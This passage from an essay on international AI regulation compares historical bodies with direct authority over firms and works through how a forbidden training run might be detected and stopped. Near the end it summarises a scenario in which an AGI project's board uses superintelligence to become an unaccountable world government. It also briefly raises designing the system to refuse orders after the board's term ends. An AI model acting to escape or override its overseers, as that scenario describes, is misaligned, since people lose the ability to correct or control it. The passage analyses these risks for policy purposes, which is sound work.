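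One court ruled on the question in 1802, in a Kentucky case about a search for hidden whiskey. The federal collector had taken a state constable along, and Judge Harry Innes held that the constable was in effect a federal officer while he helped. Innes distrusted central power, and in 1788 he had feared that Kentuckians would become "mere vassals of the Congress".

Other scholars disagree. Michael Collins thinks the Federalists meant that the union would use state officers only with the states' permission, and that nobody objected because everybody understood this. Campbell has the stronger argument about executive and judicial officers, since Gerry and Innes both spoke of a right or a power. He admits that opinion was not unanimous, and his evidence does not show that the founders would have let Congress give orders to state legislatures, a practice they had just given up.

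In practice, Congress nearly always used federal officers, partly because Federalists preferred them. Doubts about commandeering then grew, first among Federalists and later among defenders of the states. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), the governor of Ohio refused to hand over a man whom Kentucky had charged with helping an enslaved woman escape. The Supreme Court held that the governor had a duty to comply but that the federal government could not make him. The Court abandoned the second holding in 1987, ten years before *Printz*.

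Campbell also observes that a ban on commandeering changes little when most people want a programme, because the central government will hire its own staff. If the programme is contested, the extra cost of hiring them may stop it.

Marijuana is the clearest modern example. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 made growing, selling and possessing it federal crimes nationwide. In 2002 federal agents destroyed six plants that a patient had grown at home, legally under California law, and in 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could forbid even such home growing. The prohibition applied directly to individuals, but the federal drug agency has fewer than 5,000 agents, while state and local forces have roughly 700,000 officers and make nearly all marijuana arrests. By 2025, 24 states had legalised recreational use, and licensed shops were selling about $30 billion of marijuana a year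 in open violation of federal law.

When a state legalises marijuana, it stops helping to enforce the federal ban but does not resist federal enforcement, so the union has no state to fight. Applying federal law directly to individuals thus avoided a clash with the states, but the law went largely unenforced. Congress accepted some of this non-enforcement from 2014, when it barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct the states' medical marijuana laws.

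The ban still affects large firms. Most big banks avoid marijuana businesses, and the tax code denies those businesses ordinary deductions. National pharmacy chains and tobacco companies have mostly stayed out of the state-licensed trade because they have other business that the federal government could reach. This matters for AI because the regulated firms are few and large, and a developer training a frontier model is more like a pharmacy chain than a person growing a few plants at home.

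### Warrants without police

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its judges can issue a warrant against a president without asking his government. But the court has no police, and its statute obliges member states to make the arrests.

Several member states of the International Criminal Court have recently refused to hand over people it wanted. Mongolia welcomed President Putin of Russia in September 2024, despite a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Hungary received Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel in April 2025 and announced during the visit that it would leave the court. Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan prison commander, in January 2025, but two days later the government flew him home on a state aircraft. The court's judges found that all three countries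 had breached their duty. The judges could report the countries to the assembly of member states or the UN Security Council, but neither body has imposed a penalty.

In March 2025, though, Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, so it had less of a formal duty to help than Mongolia, but President Marcos had fallen out with the Duterte family. A warrant does little more than embarrass a government that refuses to act on it, though it gives a willing one a lawful way to hand somebody over.

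Outsiders can sometimes make a government willing to cooperate. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia indicted 161 people for war crimes, and by 2011 none was still a fugitive. NATO troops in Bosnia made some of the arrests. Serbia handed over other suspects because its cooperation was a condition of American aid and of membership talks with the European Union. The tribunal punished individuals, as Hamilton and Mason thought just, but it obtained some of them through outside pressure on a state.

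Members and non-members can also put pressure on the court by targeting its staff as individuals. Since February 2025 the United States, which never joined, has imposed financial sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors, and banks and technology companies have stopped serving some of them. An international AI regulator's inspectors would also rely on bank accounts and email, and could lose access to them if the regulator angered the country whose companies provide those services.

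### Contractors who can change regulators

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, comes closer to being a world regulator of firms, though only in one narrow field. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to manage minerals on the seabed outside national waters, which is about 54 per cent of the world's ocean area, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). A company that wants to explore there needs a member state to sponsor it and signs a contract with the Authority. A special chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg hears disputes between the company and the Authority.

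The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 US law. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a rule on 21 January 2026 that lets companies apply for exploration and mining together.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary the next day. It asked for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from about 25,000 in its earlier plan. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that parts of this area overlap with those the company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold under contract with the Authority. One corporate group was therefore dealing with two regulators over the same parts of the seabed.

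NOAA decided in May that the application met the requirements of the 1980 law, which moved it to the next stage. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had not let the public see the studies behind the application. The company said on 9 November that it expected a final decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Three other companies have applied for American exploration licences in the same part of the Pacific.

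The Authority's Council asked its legal commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their contracts. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first such cases since the chamber was created. They complained that they had been singled out for possible breaches without notice or reasons, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give the subsidiaries the information they had asked for and to treat them fairly while the case continues. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the case the first judicial examination of the limits on the Authority's discretion over contractors.

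A company should have such rights against an agency that can end its contract. But the orders also require the Authority to follow careful procedures against a firm whose American application is moving ahead.

The Authority could have withheld the exploration contract extension that the Nauru subsidiary wanted. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council granted the extension at its July session and postponed the long-awaited rules for commercial mining. One argument for keeping the company as a contractor is that it remains subject to the Authority's rules and judges, whereas an expelled company might deal only with Washington. After the Council session, the full assembly of 172 members held a five-day meeting that also ended without mining rules, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. More than 45 states now want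 a moratorium.

Some members wanted judges to state the law on mining by outsiders. An opinion article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, said that the assembly would consider asking the Hamburg chamber for an advisory opinion. Swissinfo reports that the environmental group WWF counted only the budget and observer status for mining companies as significant decisions, so the assembly apparently did not ask for one. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, suggests that the Council could still make the request on its own. The article argues that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty, requires the United States to prevent pollution from mining that it licenses. Sediment stirred up by the machines will not stay inside the licensed area. On this view, a state takes on more responsibility when it issues a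 licence outside the Authority.

That may well be the right reading of the law, but it puts the duty back on a state, and the Authority has no penalty for a state that ignores that duty. Other members could still refuse to let their smelters process the metal, but this exclusion would depend on each of those governments.

The citizens Hamilton wrote about could not escape a federal tax by choosing another federal government. The Metals Company has been able to do something similar because the United States, the world's largest economy, is outside the International Seabed Authority. An AI developer would find it harder to move, since it needs chips, electricity and engineers as well as a licence. But most leading developers are already in the United States, so they would not need to move if it stayed out of an AI regulator.

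### A forbidden training run

Suppose a company in a nuclear-armed member state starts training a model without authorisation. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, and the company intends to use 10^26. It has 20,000 H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second. The run passes the limit after 14 hours and finishes after 58 days. The response depends on which kind of agreement the state has joined.

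| Step | Treaty binding states | Certification of countries | Direct licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for the run | Other governments and joint inspectors | The national regulator | The body's own inspectors |
| Who finds a breach | A council of governments | The national regulator | The body, with appeal to judges |
| Who receives the order to stop | The host government | The company, from its national regulator | The company and its suppliers |
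| Who can shut down the machines | Host police | Host police | Host police |
| Penalty if the host refuses | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Trade and chip bans | Fines and bans on the company elsewhere |

Detection is uncertain in every design. The data centre would draw about 28 megawatts, or 672,000 kilowatt-hours a day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 a day in training, so a load this large would be easy to see on a power meter. But regulators could not tell from power readings alone whether the data centre was training AI or running a climate simulation. Cloud companies' billing records are more informative, and regulators could use them today, but they would not cover a company that owns its chips.

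Software that classifies computing jobs has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. If it wrongly flagged five per cent of other work, a regulator monitoring 1,000 jobs that were not AI training would get about 50 false alarms. Tamper-resistant meters on the chips would give better evidence, but by one estimate that Ansari cites, they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to come into wide use. Until then, outsiders would probably have to visit a site to confirm a suspicion.

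#### The host opposes the company

If the host government wants the run to stop, police can end it within days under any of the three designs. Direct authority helps mainly where national law has a gap. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to consular help. President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress and that the president could not make it so alone, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

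A government that had promised to prevent large training runs could be in the same position, willing to act but without a law to use against the company. Certification makes this less likely, because a country has to pass the law before it gets a certificate. A licensing body's rule would already bind the company if the country had given such rules legal force when it joined, so the police could act on a breach from the first day. The gain is modest, since a well-drafted treaty could require the same national law in advance.

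#### The host quietly shelters the company

Now suppose that the host government wants the model and hopes that nobody will notice. Under the MIRI treaty, other governments complain on the tenth day. Even if the host uses no veto and the Council decides immediately, under the draft's deadlines the host can keep inspectors out for another seven and a half days, while falsely claiming, for example, that the data centre is a weather laboratory. By the end of that delay, the run has used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the limit.

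In a certification system, the national regulator may have approved the training run under a false description, and the international organisation would struggle to notice. If the organisation did withdraw the certificate, every other member would have to restrict trade with a large economy on disputed evidence.

With a licensing body, inspectors could ask the company for its training records. Managers who lied would be personally liable, and an engineer could report the run to somebody outside the country. If 15 billion dollars of the company's 40 billion in annual sales came from other member countries, six months' exclusion from those markets would cost it 7.5 billion in sales. The other members could impose the exclusion in their own courts without the host's help. Many companies would stop the run at that point, just as large American firms stay out of the marijuana trade.

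Direct authority makes the most difference in this case, because the host can no longer protect the company by doing nothing. It would have to turn inspectors away or pay the company for its losses, and both are harder to hide.

But governments can obstruct inspections without openly defying the body. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. A host government could likewise delay visas, demand security checks or let a local court suspend the inspection for a month, half the length of this training run. The body's founding treaty would need to set short deadlines and treat a missed inspection as a breach by the company. The company would then have a reason to press its own government to admit the inspectors.

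#### The host runs the project

Finally, the government may own the data centre or have ordered the company to continue. The last resort under a treaty binding states would then be to attack a nuclear power. Certification would not apply to military systems, so a government could avoid it by moving the project to its defence ministry.

A licensing body could fine the company or issue orders against the officials in charge, but their own government would protect them. The ICC's warrant for Putin has reduced the number of countries he can visit, but it has not ended the war in Ukraine. Some officials might worry about being handed over after a change of government, as Duterte was, but few would disobey their superiors over 58 days for that reason.

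The body could also order foreign suppliers to stop sending chips, spare parts and software. This fits Hamilton's method, since the order falls on firms that courts in their own countries can punish. But 20,000 installed chips would mostly keep working until the run finished. The members would then have the same choice as under a treaty, to coerce the state or accept the model. Like the northern states in 1861, they could describe the coercion as enforcing a law against individuals, but the host would still treat it as war.

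With direct authority, the body could act earlier. If it had registered every chip since manufacture, it would have seen 20,000 of them pass to the defence ministry months before the run began, and could have told suppliers to send no more. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to track chips for much the same reason, using intelligence agencies and police as well as the makers' records. This works against a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would give much less warning about the United States, which could draw on its own companies' enormous stocks, or about China once its own factories can supply what it needs.

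## Does a limited authority over individuals stay limited?

Brutus expected a central body with its own taxes, courts and officers to expand beyond any list of subjects it was given. Three European bodies, each with direct authority over firms in a single field, mostly stayed within that field, while the American federal government grew far beyond the one Madison described. The European bodies needed their members' agreement to take on much more, whereas Congress could usually expand federal power without the states' agreement. An AI regulator would probably start out like the European bodies, but the technology would keep creating pressure to widen its rules.

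### How a narrow power widens

When people evade a rule, the body that made it has a reason to regulate what they do instead. If it licenses data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips, firms will build centres with 999 and link them together. The body must then regulate the links or the smaller centres, or let the rule fail. Its authority can expand in this way without ambitious officials, so Hamilton's assurance that national politicians would find local business dull does not address the problem.

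A body that collects its own money also tends to find new uses for it. New York and New Jersey set up the Port of New York Authority in 1921 mainly to reorganise rail freight around the harbour. It borrowed against tolls from bridges and tunnels, and by the 1970s it ran airports, a bus terminal and the World Trade Center.

People who have to obey a body soon want a court to hear their complaints and a vote on who runs it. These make the body fairer but can also expand its powers. Judges may interpret them broadly, and an elected assembly can claim to speak for the public when it asks for more.

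A body that controls something everyone needs gains influence over unrelated matters. American states set their own drinking ages, but in 1984 Congress decided to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987, and by the next year every state had complied.

Members can restrain a body by funding it one year at a time and lending it staff, since they can withdraw either. They can also require unanimous consent for any change to its powers, or set a date on which those powers lapse. Each check has a drawback. A body that depends on contributions will hesitate to fine its largest contributor, one member can block a change that everyone else needs, and a firm that knows when the powers will lapse may wait until then.

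The three European cases combined these checks in different ways.

| Body | Powers over firms and persons | Revenue | Lifespan | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission of the Danube | Licensed pilots and cargo boats, fined ships' captains, heard appeals | Tolls on ships | 1856–1948 | Gave most of its powers to Romania under a 1938 agreement; a Soviet-led conference abolished it |
| High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community | Fined coal and steel firms; could set production quotas if governments agreed | Levy on coal and steel output | 1952–1967 | Merged into the European Commission; its treaty expired in 2002 |
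| Euratom | Owns fissile material, inspects plants, can put a firm under outside management | Mainly contributions and the common European budget | Since 1958 | Still exists, run by the institutions of the European Union |

### A two-year commission on the Danube

After the Crimean War, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire set up a commission and gave it two years to clear the sandbanks at the mouths of the Danube, in Ottoman territory. *The European Commission of the Danube, 1856–1948* (Ardeleanu 2020) traces how the commission's job grew.

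A deep channel was of little use if a bad pilot wrecked the ship or boatmen stole the grain. Large ships had to unload part of their cargo into small boats (lighters) to get over the sandbar at the port of Sulina, and the lightermen often stole from it. So the Commission made pilots compulsory at the river mouth, licensed the lighters, and even banned undeclared empty space in their holds. It charged tolls according to a ship's size, but countries measured ships differently, so it also had to work out how their measurements compared. Brutus had described the same process in his example of a tax on cider.

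The Commission also came to want its own officers. In 1857 the commissioners found that an Ottoman official named Hussein had told a cashier to falsify the accounts of a tax on ships' captains. The Ottoman government held its own inquiry and cleared Hussein. The other commissioners grew less willing to rely on Ottoman officials, and in 1861 they put navigation in the delta under an inspector who swore an oath to serve the Commission. The Ottoman government still formally appointed and paid the inspector, but after 1878 the Commission did both.

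The commission made the rules, its inspector tried offenders, and the commissioners heard the appeals. In April 1880 an Austrian steamer sank a British one, the *Barita*, in fog, and six people drowned. The inspector blamed the *Barita*'s captain and fined him 150 francs. The commissioners upheld the decision, although the British commissioner thought the inspector had overlooked part of the evidence.

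The Ottoman government at first advanced the Commission money, but slowly and unreliably. In 1860 the Commission began charging tolls, which supplied about 96 per cent of its revenue. Its income rose from an average of 1.08 million francs a year in the early 1860s to 2.66 million just before the First World War. By the 1880s it had a surplus, and it began a second programme of works to deepen the channel along the whole 170-kilometre stretch that seagoing ships could use.

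The expiry date did not end the Commission. In 1861 the French and Russian commissioners suggested winding it up, but their Austrian colleague objected that the commission of riverside states meant to succeed it was not ready. The members extended it in 1866 for five years. A main reason for continuing in 1871 was a government-guaranteed loan that the Commission had until 1883 to repay. A treaty of 1883 then extended it for 21 years, with automatic renewal every three years after that unless a member gave notice that it wanted changes. The Commission, which had originally been due to end unless the members acted, would now continue by default.

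Yet its work hardly spread beyond shipping. In the early twentieth century it had a permanent office staff of 66. Governments occasionally asked it to do other things. In 1861, for example, it settled a disputed border in the delta by majority vote and recommended what taxes some local fishermen should pay. It also built a hospital at Sulina and helped to modernise the town, but it left the surrounding farms and towns alone.

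Rivalry among its members helped keep the European Commission of the Danube small. In 1866 the Ottoman delegate blocked a proposal to extend its authority upstream to the port of Brăila. The powers agreed to the extension in 1883, but Romania, which by then owned the delta, refused to accept a decision it had not been party to, and the dispute lasted into the 1930s.

In 1918 the American historian Edward Krehbiel hoped that bodies like the Danube Commission would gradually develop rules that became "the foundation of the super-state itself". But in 1938 Britain and France agreed to hand most of the commission's powers to Romania, whose foreign minister had called it "the most unbelievable anachronism" two years earlier. In 1948 the Soviet Union and its allies outvoted the United States and replaced the commission with one made up of riverside states.

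The Commission grew in the way Brutus expected such a body to grow, but not as far. The limits on it mostly protected the great powers. The Ottoman Empire, and later Romania, lost control over ships, pilots and tolls on their own territory and had to wait for a change in European politics to get it back. A small country that hosted a large AI data centre could be in the same position under a global regulator.

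### Coal, steel and uranium

Six countries, including France and West Germany, created the Coal and Steel Community in 1951. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007) explains that Germany's neighbours feared it would regain its dominance in steel while they lacked what they needed to rebuild. The High Authority, a nine-member board independent of national governments, could demand information from firms, fine them and charge a levy on their output. The treaty capped the levy at one per cent of the average value of output unless the governments, voting in a Special Council of Ministers, authorised more.

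The founders had worried mainly about scarcity, but by the end of the 1950s there was too much coal. Stocks at the pitheads rose from 7 million tons in 1957 to 22 million in 1958, and Belgian mines were in serious trouble. The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it limit each firm's production. According to CVCE (1997), an online archive on European integration, the High Authority needed the Council's approval to make the declaration.

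*Time* magazine reported that Germany opposed production quotas, that Italy and Luxembourg wanted to keep buying cheaper American coal, and that the French hinted they might not obey an order to restrict production. On 14 May 1959 the Council refused. In a press report that CVCE reproduces, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired it, denied trying to take away the power. He said the Council had only refused to let the High Authority use the power for a plan it considered too "dirigiste", meaning that the plan involved too much state direction of the economy. The High Authority had to fall back on recommendations to the governments, which were close to requisitions. Germany proposed its own measures to help the Belgian mines the same day, according to CVCE's *The Special Council of Ministers (4-14 May 1959)*.

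The High Authority could also act under Article 37 of the treaty, which it later used to let Belgium restrict its coal trade with the other members. German mining companies sued. In *Niederrheinische Bergwerks AG v High Authority* (1961), the Community's court called this "an exceptional power", subject to review by the judges. But the need for the governments' approval had been a stronger check. The governments gave their approval in 1980, when steel was in crisis. The European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, then used a power that had been in the treaty for 28 years for the first time, setting quotas for steel firms until 1988.

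The High Authority never became a general government, but it was the first stage of a much broader European integration. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the Community in 1950, had called it a first step towards a European federation. In the mid-1950s the High Authority wanted to extend integration to transport and other kinds of energy, partly because the price of coal depended on the cost of moving it. The political scientist Ernst Haas called this "spill-over" in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). The governments responded in 1957 with two treaties, which created Euratom and the European Economic Community. The Economic Community covered many more subjects, but its Commission was less independent than the High Authority because governments would pass most of the laws.

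Here the list grew because members chose to lengthen it, and each national parliament ratified the change. Later growth was less open, because the Economic Community's treaty let governments, if they were unanimous, give the Community powers that the treaty had left out but that its aims required. Joseph Weiler's *The Transformation of Europe* (1991) describes how freely they used this clause from 1973, before the treaty covered subjects such as the environment. Unanimity protected each government from the others, but it did little for parliaments or citizens when all the governments agreed. The Commission gained its present powers over AI developers after this growth, and those who ratified the 1951 coal treaty had not voted for such powers.

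Euratom has stayed closer to its original field. Under its treaty the Community owns all special fissile material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, in its members' civil industries. But whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it, so the Community has much less authority than the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted. Euratom's supply agency has the sole right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel. France bypassed the agency in the 1960s and argued that the supply rules had lapsed, but the Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971.

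The treaty also lets the Commission punish a firm directly by issuing a warning, withdrawing nuclear material, or putting the firm under an outside administrator for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel plant at Lingen under an administrator because it had exported enriched uranium by mistake. The firm sued and lost. An AI regulator with the same power could appoint someone to run a developer's data centre, but only if the host government agreed on the administrator, as Euratom's treaty requires.

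Euratom's authority grew mainly through its court. In 2002 the judges held that its power to protect people from radiation also covered the safety of nuclear installations, a subject the treaty did not mention. But in 2005 they refused to apply the treaty to a British military reactor. The treaty does not let Euratom's inspectors check material meant for weapons, so members with nuclear weapons had little to fear from it. An AI regulator could probably also win the great powers' consent by leaving out military systems, but it would then have no authority over some of the most dangerous projects.

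### A court for people on a list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to Osama bin Laden. The Security Council required every country to freeze the assets of people on the list, and the European Union did so through a regulation that bound its banks directly. Kadi was given no hearing, saw no evidence and could not appeal to any court at the UN.

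He sued the European Union instead and lost in 2005, when judges held that they could hardly review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because it breached his rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The Commission sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He sued again, and the court finally ruled in his favour in 2013, after the UN had removed him from its list.

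Meanwhile, in 2009, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from this list. From 2011, her recommendation to remove a name took effect unless the committee unanimously rejected it within 60 days or a member referred it to the Security Council. This is weaker than court review, since the Security Council can still overrule her, but it gave listed people someone they could persuade to recommend their removal.

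Kadi's lawsuits limited the UN's authority by making the UN justify its decisions to the people they affected. Lawsuits can instead widen a common body's authority when people use its law against a government. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch transport company complained that its government had raised an import duty in breach of the Economic Community's treaty, and the Court of Justice held that individuals could rely on the treaty in national courts. A year later, in an Italian dispute over a small electricity bill, the court ruled that Community law prevailed over national law. Brutus had predicted that authority would grow this way, through private lawsuits that the public would not pay attention to.

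So the drafters of an AI treaty should consider who can sue and for what. A developer challenging a licence refusal asks the judges to restrain the regulator, while a campaign group suing a government for weak enforcement asks them to extend the regulator's reach. Both may deserve a hearing, but a treaty could allow the first kind of case and leave the second to governments.

Demands for a vote are harder to meet while keeping an authority limited. The Coal and Steel Community began with an assembly of national parliamentarians that could dismiss the High Authority but not make laws. Europeans have directly elected the assembly's successor, the European Parliament, since 1979, and governments later gave it a share in making most European laws. Few people would demand a vote if an AI regulator's rules affected only thirty developers, but many would if the rules affected every owner of a powerful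 computer.

### How the American government grew

In 1860 the federal government spent about 63 million dollars, around 1.4 per cent of national output. According to the budget office's historical tables, the share was 3.4 per cent in 1930, over 40 per cent at the height of the Second World War, and about 23 per cent in 2024. The federal government, whose powers Madison described as "few and defined", now pays for most Americans' pensions and much of their medical care.

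The seventy years before the Civil War fit his description much better. In the 1830s roughly three-quarters of the federal government's civilian employees worked for the post office. In 1860 the army had about 16,000 men, and import duties supplied some 95 per cent of federal revenue. Congress had the unlimited taxing power that Brutus feared, but apart from the early years and the War of 1812 it relied mostly on the taxes he had wanted it to have.

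In *The Philadelphian System* (1995), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the union in this period was a "states-union", distinct from both a league of sovereign states and an ordinary state with a monopoly of force. Federal law reached individuals, but the militias left most armed force with the states and the citizens, and the division of powers let each part check the others. Deudney sees this arrangement as a way to avoid both anarchy among governments and rule by one of them. His account usefully corrects Hamilton and Brutus by showing that a union could govern individuals for decades without absorbing its member states.

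The arrangement also depended on favourable conditions. America had no strong neighbour, as Brutus had pointed out, and for decades Congress kept the peace by balancing free states against slave states. When the balance failed, the union fought its deadliest war and came out with an income tax, a national currency and a much stronger centre. Congress dropped the income tax in 1872, and the Supreme Court struck down a later one in 1895, but the states ratified an amendment allowing it in 1913. The tax paid for much of the centre's later growth. The states had agreed to it, although an amendment needs only three-quarters of them and binds the rest.

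The courts removed another limit. Under a law meant to keep wheat prices up, Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres of wheat for the 1941 harvest. He planted 23, mostly to feed his animals and family, and owed a penalty of $117.11. Congress could regulate only interstate trade and activity that affected it, and Filburn argued that his extra wheat would never leave the farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that the national price falls if many farmers do the same.

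The case is troubling because its economics were sound. Wheat consumed on farms was a large enough share of the crop to weaken the price rule, so a government with the power to set prices needed to regulate even the wheat Filburn grew for his own use. By the same reasoning, Congress could regulate nearly anything that people do in large numbers. The Court relied on this case in its 2005 decision on home-grown marijuana. It did find a limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, but such rulings have been rare.

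Brutus made one important mistake in predicting that the federal government would abolish the states. State and local governments run the schools, most police forces and most courts, and they employ about 20 million people, while the federal government employs fewer than 3 million civilians. But federal grants supply about a third of the states' revenue and come with conditions like the one on the drinking age. The states survived partly by doing work that the federal government pays for.

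The Danube Commission and the High Authority could not have expanded the way the US federal government did. Congress taxes citizens without asking the states, federal judges decide how far federal power reaches, and no single state can veto a change. An AI treaty would almost certainly leave its members much more control than US states have, because the United States and China would not sign otherwise.

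### What would push an AI regulator to expand

A regulator of compute would control something that most industries use. Banks, hospitals, film studios and weather services run software on the same kinds of chips that train AI models. An authority that decided who could operate 10,000 of these chips could attach conditions about energy use, workers' rights or trade with a rival country. A great power with a veto might insist on such conditions in exchange for approving the budget. The Danube Commission had far less influence because it controlled only ships' access to one river.

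Better training methods would create pressure to regulate more people even if everybody at the regulator wanted it to stay small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall by two-thirds each year if methods kept improving at the usual rate. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. After five years, the limit would be about 65 trillion operations a second, less than the roughly 80 trillion that a gaming card on sale since 2022 can perform. Gaming cards have less memory and are harder to link together, so this comparison somewhat overstates the danger, but the limit would still move toward hardware that individuals own.

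Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban some research to keep training methods from improving. The bans would apply to individual researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A rule about chips would thus extend to what some scientists may study, and they would have good reason to demand a court.

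The bans could widen too. Scher and colleagues want them to be as narrow as possible but expect that they may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI. If somebody trained a dangerous model before the treaty took effect, governments would also have to control the use of models, not just their training, which would require more intrusive measures. The original purpose would justify each expansion, as the goal of controlling the wheat price justified the penalty on Filburn.

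They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. They also propose safeguards, such as shared control between countries, narrow legal authority and openness. If they are right about superintelligence, the comparison favours the treaty, but it doesn't ensure that the authority would stay narrow. Their conditions for ending the restrictions make that harder to guarantee. Besides a way to align AI with human values, they suggest that leaders might require progress on unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Waiting for progress on unemployment alone could keep the authority in place for a very long time.

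Some pressures work against growth. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers have money and lobbyists, and governments want their taxes and technology. Neglect or repeal may be as likely as growth, especially while no disaster has frightened the public.

### A project that becomes a government

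A regulator would need years to acquire general powers. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes a much faster route involving the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as a person.

Somebody must decide what such a system should do when its instructions are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's board. If the system then speeds up AI research enough to soon produce superintelligence, the board would control capabilities that nobody else has. The board might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed, and stop others from building a rival system. It would then be a world government in practice, even if its charter did not call it one.

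The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. If rivals are only a few months behind, or if chip factories and power stations limit the pace, the advantage may never be large enough. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and the scenario as speculative. It also considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up in this position, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over.

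In this scenario the project's legal powers might not change. The Danube Commission needed tolls, warships and the consent of rival empires, and Congress needed taxpayers and soldiers. Control of the budget, unanimity and expiry dates have force because members can refuse to supply such things. A project with superintelligence could earn its own money and do without human officers, so its members would have nothing left to withhold, and these checks would no longer limit it even if they stayed in law.

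Forethought therefore wants safeguards in place before the project succeeds. It favours a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed voting shares so that no country could gain votes by rapidly growing its population. Countries outside would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty. The coalition would include only some of the world's people, but Forethought argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That is plausible if the aim is for more views to get a hearing. It will not satisfy people outside the coalition, who would live under a government they could not vote out.

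It also recommends an interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company held about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent agreements signed in 1971 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The other members had bargaining power because the Americans still needed their ground stations and telephone traffic. But a board that controlled a superintelligence could ignore the deadline, unless the system had been built to refuse the board's orders once its term ended.

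A regulator that only licenses and inspects could not become a government in this way, because it would have no powerful models of its own. But it could be given development work too. The Atomic Development Authority was supposed to do its own research on explosives, and Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban. If the regulator ran that project, it would be in charge of the most dangerous laboratory as well as the inspections.

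### What would settle the matter

The cases suggest some rules for the drafters of an AI treaty. The regulator's powers should lapse unless members vote to renew them. It should not take on debts that outlast its term, since a loan helped keep the Danube Commission alive. If the regulator had to return any surplus, a cap on its levy, like the Coal and Steel Community's, would stop rising chip sales from paying for new tasks. The treaty should forbid licence conditions unrelated to dangerous AI, and a separate organisation should run any joint development project.

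The threshold is the hardest part to design. Suppose the regulator could lower it on its own from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and national parliaments had to approve anything lower. If the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, the regulator would reach its limit in about two years. Parliaments would then have to decide in public whether to extend the rules to smaller firms and eventually to individuals. They might refuse, in which case the rule would slowly stop working. A treaty cannot guarantee that the regulator stays both narrow and effective while methods improve this fast.

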